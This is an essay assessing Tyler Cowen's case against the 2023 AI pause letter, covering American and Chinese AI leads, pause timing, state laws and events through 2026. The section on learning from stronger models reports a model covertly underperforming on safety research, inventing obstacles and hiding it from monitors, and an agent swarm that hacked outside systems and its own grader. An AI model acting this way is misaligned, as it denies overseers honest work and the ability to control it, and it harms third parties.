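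He allows an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous overnight. But he argues that anyone who expects this should be terrified about alignment, since nobody would have time to fix mistakes. He complains that people treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a decisive weapon when discussing China.

Some of this criticism applies to Cowen. His favourite precedent is the printing press, which spread across Europe within decades and did not make Mainz, where Gutenberg built it, a great power. But AI could fall somewhere between a stealth bomber and a machine god, and Alexander grants that a lead in it "might tip the balance of a badly timed war". That was close to what Cowen feared. He had told Schneider that people underrate the risk of war between great powers, and that China's drone swarms might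 beat the Americans. Even so, drones are an odd reason to oppose this pause, because by Cowen's own account China was already ahead in them, and a limit on training large language models would have done little to change that.

### Pausing later

People who accept that the lead matters can still support a pause that uses some of it. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until it is about to build something dangerous and then stops for as long as its lead allows. If China is two years behind, he says, the right length is 1.9999 years, though he is obviously joking about the precision and says that supporters would want to be very conservative. The reasoning is that alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so a six-month pause would improve safety more if it came later.

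A single leading company could do this without anyone's agreement, and Alexander notes that OpenAI and an earlier DeepMind had promised something similar, with varying believability. But the leader has to know both how far ahead it is and how close the danger is. If America believes it leads by 24 months but actually leads by 12, an 18-month pause puts it six months behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner came closest to combining Cowen's view of China with the signatories' view of the danger. He wrote that the United States "must beat China on AI", because AI that could do research as well as people could be the most powerful weapon ever built, and whoever dominated it might dominate the world. He supported the export controls. He also thought nobody yet knew how to control such AI, and he was unwilling to bet that it would behave as intended.

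He compared the choice to the pandemic, when some people wanted permanent lockdowns and others wanted to let the virus spread, and the better answer was to develop vaccines as fast as possible. For AI, he wanted billion-dollar alignment efforts by the best researchers in the field, most likely with private money. If the independent auditors found that a model could, say, help build a biological weapon or survive on the internet by itself, the laboratory would not release it until it passed safety checks. Otherwise the laboratory could "charge ahead".

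Aschenbrenner did not rule out a pause. He thought America had a limited lead over China and could use it for a pause only once, so pausing in 2023, when models were not yet catastrophically dangerous, would waste it and make later warnings less credible. The right moment might come after an AI disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, or once testers had found good evidence that one was near. This is a better answer to the letter than Cowen's because it explains what the lead is for. But it relies on companies in a race to recognise the moment and stop.

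### If China paused too

All of this assumes that America pauses alone. FLI asked for a pause by "all key actors" but offered no plan for bringing China in, so Cowen could reasonably treat the proposal as an American one. Later campaigners have been more explicit about including China. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from March 2026, points out that the activist group PauseAI wants a treaty that China must sign.

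If America and China both kept to a joint pause, America's lead would not change. Cowen's first two premises, that America leads and that its lead is valuable, would then give no reason to refuse such a pause. He needs to show that China would reject an agreement, or sign one and cheat.

His evidence that China would refuse is weak. The World Trade Organization and the United Nations have to satisfy well over a hundred governments, while a pause in 2023 mainly needed two to agree. The war in Ukraine shows that great powers fight over territory, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Alexander thinks China has the stronger incentive to stop, since it is losing. But a pause would also keep China in second place, and the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for nuclear control in 1946, when it was behind.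 China's ambassador told the Security Council in July 2023 that the UN should coordinate principles for AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*, but supporting principles requires very little of a government.

Aschenbrenner has the stronger argument, which is about cheating. The arms treaties of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones made no difference. He thinks a halt in AI would be much less stable, because better chips and algorithms make powerful models easier to build every year, and a country that broke the agreement could soon overtake everyone who had stopped.

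The harm from cheating depends on the size of the lead and on how much a cheat could hide. If China secretly continued at a quarter of its normal pace during a joint pause, it would take eight years to close a 24-month lead, but only two to close a six-month lead. Alexander believes each country could monitor the other's data centres less intrusively than inspectors have monitored nuclear sites. Cowen did not discuss inspection, so his case against a joint pause rests on his claim that no agreement was possible.

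## What has happened since, from 2023 to December 2026

No laboratory or government has tried the pause that FLI asked for, so its effects are untested. Events since 2023 can only show whether the two sides were right in their premises about politicians, China and the usefulness of stronger models.

### Two early verdicts

Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is president of FLI, said he had never expected an immediate pause. As Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI should slow down. The letter did well by that measure, since the Senate held hearings and Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. But it did not bring about the six-month pause it had called for.

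Tegmark still wanted a pause. The Decoder quotes him as saying that agreeing on safety standards would "naturally cause the pause", because companies would have to wait until their models met them. This answers Cowen's question about what would let training resume better than the letter did, but it depends on standards that nobody had agreed on. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) collects statements from signatories. The gloomiest came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

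Cowen assessed the letter in a May 2024 Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times reprinted as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He wrote that the petition had been a bad idea and "got nowhere", and that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. A Senate working group under Chuck Schumer had just proposed generous federal support for AI research, and the big companies had all released better models that spring. He added that stock markets were at new highs, which one would not expect "if the end of the world were nigh".

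Cowen's market argument is weak because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and because people who fear AI usually expect it to be very powerful, which is good for AI shares in the meantime. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) answered a later version of Cowen's challenge by saying that people worried about safety had mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as "buy Nvidia".

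Cowen also pointed out that the economist Daron Acemoglu, who signed the letter, had since published a model in which AI raises world output only modestly. This shows that someone could sign the letter without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe.

Cowen was right that the pause "got nowhere", but his column declaring the AI safety movement dead was premature. Mowshowitz, in *AI #65*, said at once that the column's timing could hardly have been worse. In *The death of the AI safety movement?* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen noted that he had drafted the column before that month's controversies at OpenAI and that his argument did not depend on them.

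### Politics without a pause

Cowen made two forecasts about American politics in that column. He thought the federal government was more interested in accelerating AI than in hindering it. He also called the hundreds of pending state bills the biggest obstacle to AI, and said that when states rush to legislate, the federal government typically ends up setting one milder national rule.

Washington had not set a national standard by December 2026, but three large states had passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will apply similar rules from 1 January 2027 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and will give them only 72 hours to report a critical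 incident. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of that revenue threshold. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois passed the first state law requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

The Illinois audits come closest to what the letter asked for. The signatories also wanted shared protocols, but under these laws each company publishes its own framework. The laws in all three states mainly require disclosure and checking, and a company that complies can train a model of any size.

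There is no sign that the laws have slowed anything, and two of the three are not yet in force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI.

In 2023 Cowen joked that the Consumer Product Safety Commission was not going to ban these models. Another consumer agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), began investigating their makers in summer 2026, according to CBS News (October 2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Cowen had warned that announcing a voluntary pause might attract investigations,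 but the laboratories had not paused when the FTC began this one.

The White House has gone back and forth on AI oversight. In May 2026 it was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release, which FLI said "could be a significant pivot" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The twenty-day ban on Anthropic's best models followed in June.

Public alarm then rose sharply in September. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic quit, saying that people in the industry privately believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) recounts that Amodei then called for slower progress and that the White House pushed back.

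On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

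Cowen's forecast about federal priorities has held up fairly well, even under strong public pressure. He was less right about the cause of polarisation, because he expected a pause to give politicians an opening to polarise AI, and they have done so without a pause. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and Congress has fought since 2025 over whether to override the state laws. Mowshowitz's guess in 2023 that regulation was coming with or without a pause looks right.

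### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the idea behind the pause letter "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants companies to take longer over each model, with outside evaluators working inside the company to confirm that they do, but he says this "does not mean halting model training". Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2023, that America should save its spare time for when the models were worth studying.

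Other chief executives quickly agreed with him. In *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, Isaac (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had also signed the 2023 letter. Altman's reply, which Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*, promised to give independent evaluators the same employee-like access. This was a real change from 2023 in what the leading laboratories were willing to say.

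Anthropic then took the closest step yet to a voluntary pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from raw data) by at least six weeks. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and to improve its alignment work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

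Cowen had argued that a delay would accomplish very little. Anthropic did have specific work to do during its six-week delay, but nobody outside the company can yet say how much safer the model will be. Cowen's question about proof still applies, because Amodei said the company would wait longer "if needed", and the company itself decides whether more time is needed.

Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports Anthropic's earlier argument that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front. Amodei wants the companies to coordinate any longer delay, and he concedes that some of this is legally difficult without government help.

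Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. This is a fair reason to want someone else to set the pace. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would hardly have chosen to delay its next model.

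### China's three-month gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity. Both comparisons leave out any models American laboratories have not released, so the true lead could be longer.

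Cowen's argument that America would lose its lead through a short pause was weak when he made it in 2023 but is strong now. By the formula L − sP, with a lead of three months, America would end up three months behind if it stopped for six months while China kept its normal pace. If China slowed to half its pace, the two would be level. With Epoch's gap of about six and a half months, America would still be ahead if China kept its normal pace, but only by two weeks.

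The same arithmetic applies to a slowdown. Running at half speed for a year costs as much progress as stopping for six months.

Yet the American lead shrank without any pause. The low estimate for June 2023 was a gap of 24 months. If the gap is three months now, Chinese laboratories made up 21 months in about 42, advancing roughly one and a half times as fast as the Americans. The two estimates come from different methods, so the ratio is rough. Still, on these figures America lost more than three times as much of its lead without a pause as it would have lost in a six-month pause if China had kept pace. Cowen could reply that a pause might have put China in front by now, but one can't simply subtract another six months from the lead, because a pause would also have left China with less to copy.

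In April 2025, Cowen argued that the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Manus were built on American foundations, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

Chips are the other limit on China's pace. In 2023, Cowen doubted that American chip policy would hold China back much. The narrowing gap seems to support his view, but the export controls had a large loophole that let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026).

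Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). If that is right, Cowen underestimated what a well-enforced control could do. China would also gain less ground during a pause, since an industry moving at half its pace would need six months to close a three-month gap. The rule is barely two weeks old, so it is too early to know. Cowen had already softened by 2025, when he thought the controls were worth trying even though he was unsure they would work.

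### Talks with Beijing

In 2023, Tegmark called the China problem "overhyped". He thought the Communist Party would be terrified that a Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow the Party, and that the US and Chinese governments therefore each had their own reasons to restrain their companies. Cowen expected no agreement. Three years later there is still no treaty limiting AI, but the two governments are talking.

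In May 2026, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including biological, nuclear and cyber risks (Salvador 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). A few weeks later, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. By the autumn, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Cowen's forecast stands, because a hotline places no limits on AI. But his reasoning that countries that could not fix the World Trade Organization could not cooperate on AI now looks too sweeping.

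The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is far shorter than that. The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, which it calls Plan A. If China were determined to race anyway, America would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

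Cowen's 2023 case had no answer to this use of a pause, as a signal that opens negotiations. But the signal would have to work quickly, or America would have to resume racing before the talks made progress. The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to negotiate their first limits on strategic weapons, and a three-month lead would not last nearly that long.

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he would protect that lead with tighter chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Whether they are right depends largely on how well the chip controls work. Even by Raschka's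 figure, America could delay for a few weeks without losing its lead, but it could not take the extra "year or two" that Amodei would like for alignment research unless China slowed down too.

### Learning from stronger models

Cowen wrote in 2023 that people could not do much more for safety until they had seen more progress in AI. Amodei, who is far more worried than Cowen, now says much the same about that period. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't.

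In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and about 16% in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

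The drop coincided with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work, which sometimes involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases, but the model hid what it was doing, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

This behaviour supports Cowen's view that some problems only become visible once somebody builds the model, since nobody could have studied it in 2023. It also weakens the hope that better models will make safety research easier, because the stronger model was the less reliable assistant here.

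A more serious failure came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small. In Cowen's account, safety normally improves as people fix failures like this one. Amodei, however, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

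Building models and fixing problems as they appear works well when the failures are small and the repairs arrive before the next big jump in ability. It also depends on companies heeding safety warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the attacks. Faster improvement leaves less time for repairs, which is the best argument for slowing down that the letter's supporters did not have in 2023.

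### Cowen in 2026

Cowen still opposes slowing AI development. On 15 March 2026, The Free Press published his column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, whose subheading says it is tempting for the government to slow AI but "our enemies won't". He also argued against nationalising the laboratories, saying that private companies built the best models even in China and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises the column and mentions Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on AI data centres as background.

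His view of American power is more guarded than in his 2023 essay, where he counted a longer American hegemony among the benefits of going ahead. He still likes its cultural side. In February he said in The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026) that the smartest AIs are very Western, and that this is arguably the biggest soft power win in history. But he ended the March column by saying that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which might become "the bad guy itself", in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026). He cited the Vietnam War as an example of what America can do when it goes wrong, and recommended a dash of the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s and 1970s.

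He had already told Schneider in 2022 that American dominance worried him, so this isn't quite a reversal, but it does make his China argument harder to apply. If an unconstrained America is the greatest danger, a longer American lead is partly harmful, and he needs some way to restrain the government without slowing the companies that supply it. He suggests prudent military procurement and a public that distrusts its own government, but these are weak restraints.

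In August, a friend asked Cowen what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered, "Not much." He wrote in The Free Press that the logic of the technology would influence the pace more than anything else. He thought even a financial crash would leave the foundations in place, as the dot-com crash had left Amazon and Google. He was untroubled by the hedge fund Situational Awareness's loss of $35 billion in two weeks of July.

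This repeats Cowen's "no stasis" argument of 2023, and it is hard to reconcile with the March column. If little can slow AI, it is hard to see how a government could lose the race by slowing it down. The two are consistent only if he means that America can slow its own AI development while the rest of the world continues. The assumption that the rest of the world would continue has been the weakest part of his case since 2023, and he has still not said what he would think of a pause that China joined.
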